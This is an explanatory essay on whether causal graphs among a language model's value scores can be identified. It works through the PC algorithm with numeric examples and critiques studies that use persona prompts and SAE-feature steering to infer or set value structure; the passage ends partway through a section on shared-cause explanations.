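# When can causal structure among a language model's values be identified?

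## What a causal graph of values claims and how one is learned from data

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People ask these models for advice, and many of their questions involve values, such as whether to obey a rule that looks pointless or leave a safe job for an interesting one. Researchers therefore give the models questionnaires, usually ones that psychologists wrote for people, and turn the answers into numbers. A value dimension is a named value, such as Security or Achievement, on which researchers score a model. The model's value score on a dimension is the number computed from its answers to several questions.

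Value scores tend to move together. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) told six models to answer as a person who cares about one particular value. The models scored nearly as high on closely related values as on the one in the prompt, and lower on distant values. Perhaps values affect one another, so that a model with more Security ends up with more Conformity. A causal graph is a diagram of such hypotheses, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A while holding the other variables in the graph fixed would change B. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for two models in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*. But two scores could also rise together because a persona in the prompt raises both, or because the questions used to measure them overlap in meaning. Data can support an arrow only if they can rule out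 such alternatives.

### From answers to value scores

Much of the method comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of human values dates from 1992. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a questionnaire made of short portraits. One of them begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her." Respondents mark how much this person is like them, in one of six boxes from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", so they don't have to say outright that they value independence. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a 21-item version in which each value's score is the mean of the ratings on its items. Security, Conformity and Tradition have two items each. Some people rate nearly everything as important, so Schwartz recommends correcting for each person's average rating, for instance by subtracting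 it from their answers.

Rozen and colleagues gave models a longer version of the same questionnaire, with 57 items for 19 narrower values. They averaged the answers to the three items for each value, then subtracted the mean of all the answers in the same conversation.

In *ValueBench*, Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) turned questionnaire statements into requests for advice and let the model answer freely. They had doubts about asking a model to rate itself, because models often reply that, as AIs, they lack the trait in question, and the ratings they do give can disagree with the advice they offer users. A second model, GPT-4 Turbo, rated each answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes). Where a yes would count against the value, the researchers subtracted the rating from ten. They then averaged the results for each value. The collection covers 453 value dimensions from 44 inventories.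 In a random sample of cases, human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about relative scores 80% of the time, which is decent but leaves a fair amount of judging error in the scores even before any causal analysis.

Kang and colleagues used the same collection with a coarser scale. They sorted answers into yes, no and unsure, then scored each answer +1 if it favoured the value, −1 if it went against it and 0 if it was unsure. The average of these scores is the model's value score. For Achievement, answering "no" when asked whether to hang around doing nothing scores +1. A model that gave 12 answers in favour of a value, 5 against and 3 unsure would have a value score of (12 − 5)/20, or 0.35.

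One completed questionnaire yields one row of data, with a single score for each value dimension. One row is not enough to compute a correlation, and a model that always picks the most likely next word gives the same row every time. Researchers get more varied rows by changing the conditions, most often with a role prompt, an instruction that gives the model a persona. Kang and colleagues built their personas from a name, a gender, a job and a personality type, so the model might answer as Molly Lopez, an energy manager. When Rozen and colleagues used the plain questionnaire instructions 300 times, the answers hardly varied, and for one model some values did not vary at all, so correlations involving those values could not be computed. The "population" behind a graph of a model's values is thus a set of personas and settings chosen by researchers, rather than a sample of individuals as in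 a survey of people.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values by the goal each expresses. Security means the safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and the self. Conformity means restraining actions and impulses that would upset others or break social expectations, and Tradition means respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion. The other seven are Power, Achievement, Hedonism, Stimulation, Self-Direction, Universalism and Benevolence.

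The theory arranges the ten values in a circle. Nearby values have similar motives, and a single action can often serve both. Values on opposite sides conflict because acting on one tends to hinder the other. For example, someone who seeks novelty will find it hard to preserve old customs. The circle can be summarised by two broad contrasts: Self-Direction and Stimulation, which favour change, oppose Security, Conformity and Tradition, which favour order; and Power and Achievement oppose Universalism and Benevolence. In a later summary, Schwartz (2022) puts Conformity and Tradition in a single wedge because they share a broad goal, with Tradition on the outer edge because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values.

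The circle has good support in human data. Schwartz reports the same basic structure in samples from 67 nations. One study of Israeli students measured every value with two questionnaires. Conformity on one questionnaire correlated at 0.32 with Security and 0.27 with Tradition on the other, but at −0.27 with Stimulation and −0.30 with Hedonism.

In language models, the circular arrangement of values depends heavily on the prompt. Rozen and colleagues mapped the values in two dimensions so that distances reflected correlations, laid this map over the human one, and summed the squared distances between matching points. For an early version of GPT-4 at temperature zero, the total was 0.92 under the plain instructions and 0.23 when each prompt named a value to care about.

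The circle is only a starting point for a causal graph because closeness is symmetric. Security is as close to Conformity as Conformity is to Security, so their positions don't show which value, if either, affects the other.

### What an arrow asserts

The usual reading of an arrow comes from the interventionist account of causation, in which a causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably exogenous process, one that comes from outside the system and need not involve a human being. An arrow from Security to Conformity therefore implies that if something from outside raised a model's Security and left the remaining values in the graph alone, its Conformity would change. This is a stronger claim than that personas high in one are high in the other.

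Take three values in a chain, Security → Conformity → Tradition, with invented effects of 0.6 and 0.5:

Conformity = 0.6 × Security + other influences

Tradition = 0.5 × Conformity + other influences

Suppose that every score has mean zero and variance one, and that the "other influences" are unrelated to each other and to Security. Security is a parent of Conformity because an arrow runs directly from Security to Conformity. Tradition is a descendant of Security because following the arrows forward from Security leads to Tradition. There is no arrow directly from Security to Tradition because changing Security while holding Conformity fixed would not change Tradition. When Conformity is free to vary, raising Security by one unit raises Conformity by 0.6 and therefore Tradition by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

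Researchers rarely know the equations at the start, so they have to infer the arrows from a table of scores. This requires assumptions about how the scores relate to the arrows. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sets out the standard assumptions.

The causal Markov condition is the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. In the chain, this means that among personas with the same Conformity score, knowing the Security score would not help predict the Tradition score.

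Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the shape of the graph rather than from effects that cancel. It would fail if Security also lowered Tradition directly by 0.30, exactly as much as it raises Tradition through Conformity. Security and Tradition would then look unrelated despite being causally connected.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two or more of the measured ones. For example, the assumption fails if a role prompt casts the model as a cautious accountant, this persona raises both Security and Conformity, and the analysis leaves the persona out.

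Acyclicity is the assumption that no variable affects itself through a loop of arrows. It excludes a graph in which Security raises Conformity and Conformity raises Security.

*Causation, Prediction, and Search*, a standard book on the subject, lists the Markov and faithfulness conditions among its axioms. Both are assumptions about how the scores arise, and the method that follows does not test them.

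### The PC algorithm

Kang and colleagues learned their graphs with the PC algorithm, named after the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991. The algorithm uses tests of conditional independence, which check whether two variables are still related among cases that agree on some third variable or set of variables. It has four steps.

1. Join every pair of variables with an edge that has no direction.
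2. Delete the edge between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given some set of other variables. Start with the empty set, then condition on one variable at a time, then on two, and so on, choosing from the variables still joined to the pair. For each deleted edge, record the set that made the two variables independent, known as the separating set.
3. Look for triples in which X and Y both have an edge to Z but not to each other. If Z is absent from the separating set of X and Y, point both edges at Z. A variable that receives two arrows in this way is a collider.
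4. Give a direction to as many of the remaining edges as possible, using only the rule that no direction may create a new collider or a loop.

The deletion step depends on a theorem given in the *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*. Under the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, two variables have an edge between them exactly when conditioning on any subset of the remaining variables leaves them dependent. Finding one subset that makes them independent is therefore enough to remove the edge permanently.

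With continuous scores the test is usually a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two variables after one removes the linear effect of others. Averin and colleagues note that a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly normal, and that the equivalence can fail otherwise. For Security (S) and Tradition (T) given Conformity (C), the formula is

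(r_ST − r_SC × r_CT) / √((1 − r_SC²)(1 − r_CT²))

where r_ST is the ordinary correlation between Security and Tradition, and so on.

In the chain, Security and Conformity correlate at 0.6, Conformity and Tradition at 0.5, and Security and Tradition at 0.30. None of these correlations is zero, so the algorithm keeps all three edges when it conditions on the empty set. In the next round, the numerator of the partial correlation between Security and Tradition given Conformity is 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5, which is zero. The algorithm deletes that edge and records Conformity as the separating set. It keeps the other two edges because the partial correlation of Security and Conformity given Tradition is about 0.54, and that of Conformity and Tradition given Security is about 0.42.

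This leaves Security – Conformity – Tradition, a triple whose ends have no edge between them. Conformity is in the separating set, so step 3 does not make it a collider, and step 4 has no arrow to start from. The algorithm stops with two undirected edges, even though the scores came from a chain with two arrows.

A fourth value can change this. Suppose that Benevolence also raises Conformity and is unrelated to Security. The algorithm then deletes the edge between Security and Benevolence with an empty separating set. Because both values still have an edge to Conformity, which is not in the separating set, step 3 points both edges at Conformity. Step 4 can then direct the edge between Conformity and Tradition. If that edge pointed at Conformity, it would form a new collider with the edge from Security, but the earlier tests ruled out a collider there. The edge must therefore run from Conformity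 to Tradition. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (2012) lists this as its first orientation rule. Another rule directs an edge wherever the opposite direction would close a loop.

So the algorithm can orient the arrow into Tradition without any intervention on the model, but only because Benevolence is included and is independent of Security. Schwartz's theory gives some reason to doubt that such colliders will be common among values. If most values correlate with most others, as neighbours or as opposites, few pairs will be uncorrelated.

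### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

The PC algorithm found no directions in the three-value chain because other graphs fit the same correlations. In the reversed chain, Tradition raises Conformity by 0.5 and Conformity raises Security by 0.6. Security and Tradition still correlate at 0.30, and their partial correlation given Conformity is still zero. The same holds for a fork in which Conformity raises Security by 0.6 and Tradition by 0.5, and Security and Tradition have no effect on each other or on Conformity. If the scores are jointly normal, all three graphs produce the same distribution of the data, not only the same correlations.

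In a collider, by contrast, Security and Tradition both point at Conformity. With the same effects of 0.6 and 0.5, Security and Tradition are uncorrelated, but conditioning on Conformity makes them dependent, with a partial correlation of about −0.43. For example, if a persona scores high on Conformity and low on Security, something else must have raised its Conformity, and Tradition is a likely candidate.

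The general rule, called d-separation, is that a path between two variables transmits association unless something blocks it. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or a fork blocks the path. A collider blocks the path unless we condition on it or on one of its descendants. Chains and forks therefore produce the same pattern of conditional independence in the data, which differs from the pattern colliders produce.

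An equivalence class is a set of causal graphs that cannot be distinguished using the available data. If the data only show which variables are independent, all graphs in a class have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders, as Averin and colleagues explain. The chain, its reverse and the fork form one class, and the collider is in a class of its own. The PC algorithm outputs a graph that represents a whole class, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain edge where the direction varies. According to *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012), the true graph is guaranteed to be in that class if the Markov and faithfulness conditions hold and the independence tests are all correct.

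### Why a larger sample does not supply the missing arrows

A causal graph or effect is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) formally defines a causal quantity as identifiable in theory if any two causal models that produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for that quantity. The effect of Security on Tradition is not identifiable by this definition, because the chain and the fork produce the same distribution but the effect is 0.30 in the chain and zero in the fork. Data from a million more personas would give a more precise estimate of the 0.30 correlation but would not rule out either graph.

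Stronger assumptions can shrink the class. Bynum and colleagues point out that some quantities become identifiable if one assumes, for example, linear effects and non-normal noise. An arrow identified this way depends on those assumptions as well as the data, so it is no more certain than they are.

Small samples cause a separate problem because the test can miss real dependences. The common test for a partial correlation r multiplies ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) by √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of rows and k the number of variables conditioned on. At the usual 5% level, the variables count as dependent if the absolute value of the result exceeds 1.96. Suppose a researcher has 30 rows from the Security–Conformity–Tradition chain, and the sample correlations equal the true ones. The result for Security and Tradition is 1.61, so the test misses their dependence, and the algorithm deletes the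 edge between them in the first round with an empty separating set. The edges connecting Conformity to Security and Tradition survive their tests. Because Conformity is not in the empty separating set, the algorithm treats it as a collider and draws an arrow from Tradition to Conformity, which is backwards.

With 44 rows, the same correlation of 0.30 would pass the threshold, and the algorithm would return the correct pair of undirected edges. The extra data would remove the false arrow, but no amount of data would produce the true one. Averin and colleagues list correct statistical decisions as a further assumption of the method and consider it arguably the most fragile in practice. That seems right for the choice of test and sample size, which an analyst controls, but a significant result does not establish the direction of an edge.

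### Steering, and what the arrows are for

Questionnaire scores on their own are evidence of association. In *Position*, a paper on how to support causal claims about the insides of language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that evidence that A correlates with B does not justify claiming that changing A changes B. Researchers can try to test the causal claim directly by altering a model as it runs and giving it the questionnaire again.

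A role prompt is the simplest way to do this, though a persona is likely to shift many values at once. Activation steering shifts the model's behaviour by changing its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer passes on as the model processes a text. Researchers usually change them by adding a fixed vector.

The vector may come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activations from a small number of active components. The SAE splits the model's internal state into directions called SAE features. Kang and colleagues took features that were strongly active on the words "your values" in the prompt and multiplied the strength of one feature at a time by 100. An SAE feature does not necessarily match a single value. Joshi and colleagues stress that although training yields a set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, this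 does not show that the set is unique or that a human label for a feature captures what the feature does.

*Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, discusses what hard and soft interventions can each contribute to causal discovery. A hard intervention completely determines a variable's value. Fixing Conformity at 1 whatever the level of Security, for example, would remove the arrow from Security to Conformity for as long as the intervention lasted. A soft intervention shifts a variable but leaves its usual causes acting on it, as when something adds 0.8 to Conformity and Security still contributes its 0.6 per unit. Steering a value looks more like a soft intervention. A researcher can set an activation to a fixed number, but a value score is an average over many answers, and no setting inside the model holds that average at a chosen level.

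Either kind is a single-target intervention if it acts directly on one variable and affects others only through that variable. Steering can then distinguish between graphs that questionnaire answers cannot. An off-target change is a change in any value other than the one the researcher steered.

Arrows are of practical interest because they can help forecast these off-target changes. Someone who wants a model to put more weight on Conformity would like to know beforehand whether Tradition will rise as well. According to a causal graph, descendants of the steered value may change, and all other values should stay the same. Kang and colleagues built their graphs to make such forecasts. The table gives the forecasts for the three-value example, assuming that the intervention acts on one value only and adds one unit to it.

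| Graph | Correlation of Security and Tradition | Partial correlation given Conformity | If Security rises by 1 | If Conformity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security → Conformity → Tradition | 0.30 | 0 | Conformity +0.6, Tradition +0.30 | Tradition +0.5 |
| Security ← Conformity ← Tradition | 0.30 | 0 | no other change | Security +0.6 |
| Security ← Conformity → Tradition | 0.30 | 0 | no other change | Security +0.6, Tradition +0.5 |
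| Security → Conformity ← Tradition | 0 | −0.43 | Conformity +0.6 | no other change |

The graphs in the first three rows have identical correlations but predict three different effects of raising Conformity. A developer who picked the reversed chain would expect Tradition to stay the same. If the fork were the true graph, Tradition would rise by half a unit, and the developer could not have predicted this from the original questionnaire data.

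## The view that a model's values form a discoverable causal graph

Kang and colleagues argue that "a latent causal value graph underlies the value dimensions of LLMs". On this view, when a persona or a change in the activations shifts one value, the shift spreads along the graph's arrows to other values. They also argue that a questionnaire can reveal enough of the graph to predict these side effects of steering.

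The motivation is practical. Developers usually train models towards a few broad goals, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, whereas human values have hundreds of dimensions. Retraining a model for each one would cost too much. Steering takes little enough compute to do while the model runs, but it is of limited use if nobody can predict its side effects.

The best evidence for the view is that the graphs did better than a rival in a forecasting test on personas and questions not used to build them. GPT-4o drew up the rival from the meanings of the value words. Any other account of why values vary together has to explain this result.

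### How Kang and colleagues built their graphs

Kang and colleagues studied two small open models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, and left larger ones to future research. They used the 17 value dimensions in the ValueBench collection that have more than 20 questions each, which is enough to average over. Five are personal strengths or aims (Achievement, Empathy, Resilience, Understanding and Positive Coping), and six are named after broad fields of interest (Religious, Political, Economic, Social, Aesthetic and Theoretical). The other six are Organization, Breadth of Interest, Uncertainty Avoidance, Social Complexity, Social Cynicism and Anxiety Disorder. Anxiety Disorder is an odd thing to call a value, since people don't strive for it.

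Each prompt told the model to answer according to its values, described a persona, and showed two sample answers to another question, one yes and one no, each with a reason. The model then wrote a thought and an answer. Simple rules sorted most answers into yes, no and unsure, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The value score was the average of the resulting marks, each of which was +1, 0 or −1.

The researchers generated 125 personas and set 25 aside for the test. The other 100, plus an empty persona, made 101 training roles. They crossed these with 25 SAE features, each amplified 100 times on its own. The features came from layer 12 of Gemma and layer 25 of Llama. This gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 rows for each model, with 17 value scores in each row. (The full results list only 24 features per model, so one of the 25 conditions may be the model without steering.)

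They also split the questions, using 70% to build the graphs and 30% to test them. For each combination of persona and feature, they drew a random 40% of the questions used for building, so that a few peculiar questions could not affect every row. A value with 21 questions has about 15 for building, so its score in any one row is the average of about six answers.

They then ran the PC algorithm at the 5% level. With 2,525 rows, the test treats any partial correlation above about 0.04 as a dependence, so the algorithm can keep an edge between two values that are only weakly related. This threshold assumes that the rows are independent, although each persona appears in 25 of them and each feature in 101. The algorithm had no labels for persona or feature, so it could not adjust for them if either was a shared cause of several values.

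Before drawing the graphs, Kang and colleagues applied a transitive reduction, which removes an arrow whenever a longer route already leads from its start to its end. If the full graph had arrows from Understanding to Empathy, from Empathy to Social, and directly from Understanding to Social, the drawing would leave out the direct arrow. Social would still be a descendant of Understanding, so the reduction doesn't change forecasts about descendants. But a missing arrow in the drawing, unlike one in an ordinary causal graph, doesn't mean that one value has no direct effect on another.

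### Edges without a direction

The PC algorithm often leaves some edges undirected. However, Kang and colleagues describe their graphs as directed, and transitive reduction has a unique result only for a directed graph without cycles. They therefore presumably gave every edge a direction before drawing the figures. They do not explain how, or report how many edges the algorithm left undirected.

How an analyst handles undirected edges can change the forecasts completely. For the chain of Security, Conformity and Tradition, the algorithm returns two undirected edges. If the analyst discards them, none of the three values has any descendants. If the analyst reads each edge as an arrow in both directions, every value is a descendant of every other. If the analyst instead picks one graph from the equivalence class, the result depends on which one. Security → Conformity → Tradition gives Security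 two descendants and Tradition none, and the reversed chain swaps those counts.

Some software orients any remaining undirected edges by the order in which the variables appear in the table. That would be harmless in a graph that only shows which values are related, but it would be a serious problem in one meant to forecast effects. Kang and colleagues released their code and data, so someone could rerun the analysis, count the undirected edges and check whether the results hold when those edges are oriented differently. Until then, it is unclear which of the published arrows come from the data.

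### The forecasting test

Suppose the steered value is Achievement. For role prompts, Kang and colleagues start from a baseline persona and find the held-out personas whose Achievement score differs from the baseline. They then check how often another value, such as Empathy, also differs. If Achievement differs for 20 personas and Empathy differs for 14 of those 20, the rate for Empathy is 0.70. For SAE features, they keep the baseline persona and compare its scores with and without each feature. Any difference counts as a change, whatever its size or direction.

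They average these rates over Achievement's "successors" in the graph, and separately over all the other values. "Successors" seems to mean all descendants, because they also discuss values several steps away from the target. If the graph were correct, steering acted on Achievement alone, and every effect were large enough to detect, the descendants would always change and the non-descendants never would.

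The table gives the published rates for the discovered graphs and for a reference graph that GPT-4o wrote. The gap is the rate for descendants minus the rate for non-descendants.

| Model and method | Discovered graph: descendants | Discovered graph: non-descendants | Gap | GPT-4o graph: descendants | GPT-4o graph: non-descendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 0.69 | 0.56 | +0.13 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
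| Gemma, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | +0.06 | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.10 |
| Llama, role prompts | 0.57 | 0.47 | +0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Llama, SAE features | 0.74 | 0.46 | +0.28 | 0.49 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The discovered graphs have a positive gap in all four settings. Kang and colleagues point out that the lowest rate for descendants in these graphs, 0.57, is above the highest in the GPT-4o graph, 0.51. The personas and questions were new, so this result cannot come from memorising how the model responds to a particular character or wording. The graphs also have some success with two quite different ways of changing the model.

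Most of the gaps are small, though. Under SAE steering of Gemma, descendants change 57% of the time and non-descendants 51%, so the graph would give a developer little help in predicting which values will change. The result for Llama under SAE steering is much better, but even there the values that should have stayed the same changed in 46% of cases.

Kang and colleagues offer explanations for the misses. Non-descendants may change because steering also acts directly on values other than the target. Descendants may fail to change because other values cancel the effect, or because it fades over several steps. These explanations are plausible, but together they can account for any individual miss, so only the gap can support the graphs. The gap might also occur without causation between the values, since values with a shared cause would change together.

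The negative gaps of the GPT-4o graph are a little strange. Shuffling the names of the values on any graph would give an average gap close to zero, so the reference graph did slightly worse than a random one. This could be chance, since this is one graph and the four settings share personas and questions. It could also mean that GPT-4o happened to put values that rarely change at the ends of its arrows. In that case, part of the discovered graphs' advantage over it would come from a weak baseline.

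Kang and colleagues also credit their approach with "effectively mitigating unexpected side effects", but their test does not show this. They scored both graphs on the same experiments, so the same values changed in both cases, and the graphs differ only in which of those changes count as unexpected. Showing that a graph reduces side effects would require using it to choose how to steer the model, then finding fewer unwanted changes than without it.

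### How many values each method moves

Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for SAE features. Kang and colleagues conclude that SAE steering is more precise because it acts directly on fewer values, while a persona acts on many at once. They still recommend role prompts when no SAE feature has the desired effect.

The averages differ greatly, but the rates for non-descendants change little, falling from 0.56 to 0.51 in Gemma and from 0.47 to 0.46 in Llama. One reason may be that the rates include only features that moved the target value, so a feature that does almost nothing lowers the average number of values moved without affecting the rates. Each SAE rate is also based on few cases, because a typical value responds to about six of the 25 features, going by the published averages.

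One of the averages is hard to reconcile with the table. Role prompts reportedly change an average of 14.6 of Gemma's 17 values, or 86%, but the table's rates for the same setting are only 69% for descendants and 56% for non-descendants. The average probably comes from different data or a different definition of change. Kang and colleagues do not define it, so I would not rely on the exact figure.

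### Whether steering changed values or only answers

Kang and colleagues have some good evidence that multiplying a feature by 100 doesn't simply scramble the model's answers. In one example, they steered Gemma with a feature that lowered Achievement. Before steering, Gemma answered no to a question about hanging around doing nothing and yes to one about continuing until everything is perfect. After steering, it reversed both answers and gave sensible reasons for each. The two questions have little wording in common, so the feature seems to affect something more general than the response to a particular phrase.

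With steering, the rate at which the model's answer contradicted the thought it had just written rose from 0.18 to 0.20 in Gemma and stayed at 0.15 in Llama, so steering did not noticeably damage the link between reasons and answers. When a feature changed a model's answers to several questions about the same value, about one change in five went in the opposite direction to the rest. The changes were far from perfectly consistent, but more consistent than if steering had scrambled the answers.

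For each feature and value, the researchers also recorded the shares of personas whose score rose, fell or stayed the same. They compared these shares between the training and test data using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions match exactly. Average similarity per feature ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 in Gemma and from 0.79 to 0.99 in Llama. High similarity does not always mean that steering worked, because a feature that leaves nearly every persona unchanged in both sets also scores close to 1. The feature from the Achievement example had a similarity of 0.96 for Achievement but 0.10 for Social Cynicism, so of these two effects, only the one on Achievement carried over to new personas and questions.

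A further comparison used explicit instructions to favour or disfavour a value, along with the value's definition. In Gemma, SAE features were better than these instructions at raising values and worse at lowering them. The reverse was true in Llama. The evidence that steering can shift a value in a fairly general way is stronger than the evidence for any particular causal arrow between values. A feature could reliably shift both Achievement and Resilience without either value affecting the other.

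Using a single graph per model also means assuming that values affect one another in the same way whatever the question. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) instead uses a "causal Jacobian", a matrix of effects among value dimensions that can differ from one question to the next. After labelling 1,255 climate questions from StackExchange, the researchers grouped twelve candidate dimensions into four. They found that the effects vary systematically with the type of question and list this as a limitation. If the same is true of the ValueBench questions, a graph learned from average scores would blend several patterns, and some of its arrows might hold for only some of the questions.

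### The comparison with human values

Kang and colleagues also claim that, despite alignment training, the structure of a model's values "remains significantly different from human value systems". They use GPT-4o's graph as a reference, taking it to represent common human knowledge about values. Because it predicts the models' changes less accurately than the discovered graphs do, they infer that the models' values have a structure of their own, which neither Schwartz's theory nor the meanings of the words would reveal.

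The reference graph is a poor stand-in for human values. The prompt gave GPT-4o the list of 17 values and told it to find causal links using common sense and principles such as Schwartz's theory, and to include as many relevant ones as possible. It also contained four example arrows:

- Understanding → Empathy
- Resilience → Positive Coping
- Anxiety Disorder → Uncertainty Avoidance
- Social Cynicism → Social Complexity

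All eight names are on the list, so GPT-4o started with four suggested answers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Causal Graph Guided Steering of LLM Values via Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the captions labeled the reference graph "human annotated", although according to the text, GPT-4 had generated it.

Schwartz's theory could not have supplied the arrows. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes his circle in the usual way, as showing which motives are compatible and which conflict, and neither relation has a direction. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies behind the circle offer little insight into causation. Achievement is also the only one of their 17 values that shares a name with one of Schwartz's ten. GPT-4o therefore had to guess nearly all of the arrows.

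Gemma and Llama also wrote causal graphs of values to serve as reference graphs, and these predicted changes in the models' own scores no better than GPT-4o's graph had. This suggests that a model's account of how values are related is a poor guide to how its own scores change. Another reference graph linked values that ValueBench places under the same broader heading. It had so few edges that its results were unreliable, and in some cases it did better than the discovered graph.

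In an online survey, 47 valid participants judged whether one value directly causes the other, and in which direction, for each of the 136 possible pairs. The resulting graph also did worse than the discovered ones. This is closer to a human comparison, but participants were giving their theories about values, and people can be wrong about what influences their own values. Someone may believe that understanding leads to empathy even if the two aren't causally related in anyone, including themselves.

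Kang and colleagues did not directly compare human and model values, which would have meant giving people the same questionnaire as the models, running the same algorithm on their answers and comparing the two graphs. Their tests show that a graph fitted to a model's answers predicts that model better than reference graphs that were not fitted to any data. We should expect this result even if human and model values had exactly the same structure, because the reference graphs might predict people just as badly.

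There is better evidence that models and people differ in how their answers relate to one another, though it concerns correlations rather than causes. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with human respondents to the World Values Survey in five countries and three languages. He introduced self-correlation distance, a measure of whether answers to different questions are related in the same way in models as in people. A model could agree closely with the average human answer to each question and still fail to reproduce these relationships. The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering and on whether he sampled many answers or took the most likely one.

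Rozen and colleagues also found that the arrangement of values in an early GPT-4 was close to the human circle under one kind of prompt and far from it under another. So it seems likely that models' value scores often correlate with one another differently than human scores do. Whether the causal structure also differs is still unknown, because none of these studies has established it for either models or humans.

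### COUPLE, a causal model built by assumption

Some work describes values in causal terms without trying to discover a graph. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents COUPLE, a system for making a model's answers match a chosen set of priorities, such as 5 out of 5 for Security and 4 for Universalism. COUPLE uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes within the model and on outside influences.

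The model has four main variables: the question, the value profile, a set of short "value concepts", and the response. Each concept is a phrase that expresses a value in the context of the question, such as "reflect important school traditions" in an answer about uniforms. The value profile and the question determine the concepts, which together with the question determine the response. Outside influences such as tone and style can affect both the concepts and the response. The value profile has no parents, and no arrows connect one value to another.

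Guo and colleagues say that their model captures complex interdependence among values. They represent it by labelling pairs of values as congruent, opposite or irrelevant, and by a "covariance matrix" that in practice records which values have higher target scores. Neither the labels nor the matrix has a direction, and the labels play much the same role as closeness on Schwartz's circle.

COUPLE rewrites an answer in three steps, each carried out by prompting a language model:

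1. Extract the value concepts from the original answer and infer a score from 1 to 5 for each value.
2. Replace the inferred scores with the target scores.
3. Generate new concepts that fit the target scores, then write a new answer from them.

For example, an original answer might defend school uniforms because they preserve tradition and discipline. If the target profile gives Self-Direction a 5, the new answer argues that choosing one's clothes supports independence. Guo and colleagues call replacing the scores a causal intervention. But this replacement changes numbers in a prompt, so it doesn't show how changing one of a model's values would affect the others.

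The system works as intended. On 396 questions about contested issues, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, its average error was 1.433, against 1.975 for the best of the other prompting methods. In 64% of comparisons, human judges preferred its answers to those from a prompt that only listed the target scores, and in 10% they preferred the simpler method's answers. The units of the error are unclear, because two scores between 1 and 5 cannot differ by more than 4, yet the unmodified model had an error of 5.491 for one profile. The comparison between methods is probably still informative.

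Guo and colleagues specified the arrows in advance instead of learning a causal structure from data. They prompted the language model to work out how the values in the profile are related, and gave it part of the answer by telling it to weaken a concept when an opposing value has a high score. They did use human ratings to refine the scoring criteria, and they fine-tuned smaller models on answers that COUPLE had generated. These steps affect how well the system scores and writes answers, but they could not reveal whether one value affects another.

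Three experiments tested some of the structure. Leaving out the step that infers values from the original answer raised the error from 1.433 to 1.873, and leaving out the value concepts raised it to 1.812. Removing only the concepts related to Achievement lowered the average Achievement score of the answers from 4.18 to 3.36, against a target of 4. This is decent evidence that the concepts influence the final answer, as the causal model assumes, but one would also expect it from a system that tells a language model to write its answer from those concepts.

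Guo and colleagues came closest to testing relations among values in an experiment with 100 cases. They picked values unrelated to the question at random, marked them as important, and found that the error rose only from 1.28 to 1.33. They took this to support "the robustness of the learned causal structure", but they had not learned a causal structure. The prompt for the final answer already tells the model to leave out any value that need not be mentioned, so unrelated values would have little effect whether or not the labels were right. A more demanding test would be to swap the labels, so that COUPLE treated congruent values as opposite, and check whether its answers got worse. Even that would test only whether the labels help in writing answers, because COUPLE has no arrows between values.

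## The view that shared causes explain why values move together

The main alternative to the causal value graph is the view that something outside the graph changes many values at once. For example, a cautious-accountant persona might raise both Security and Conformity. The resulting correlations would look like effects of one value on another, but would come from the shared cause.

A hidden shared cause would violate causal sufficiency, which the PC algorithm assumes. If such a cause explains the whole correlation between Security and Conformity, raising Security alone would leave Conformity unchanged, even if the algorithm draws an arrow from Security to Conformity. The graph could still predict better than chance in Kang and colleagues' forecasting test, since values with a shared cause tend to change together.

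The shared cause could be a habit of answering yes or no, a preference for socially approved answers, the persona in the prompt, or post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Much of the evidence comes from comparing different models, whereas a value graph describes variation within a single model.

### A common dimension across questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. The questionnaires covered personality, anxiety, emotion regulation, well-being and values, and included a survey by Schwartz. For each questionnaire, they reduced a model's answers to one summary score that followed a leading pattern of differences between models. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that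 captures the most variation. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had an absolute correlation above 0.5 with the first component.

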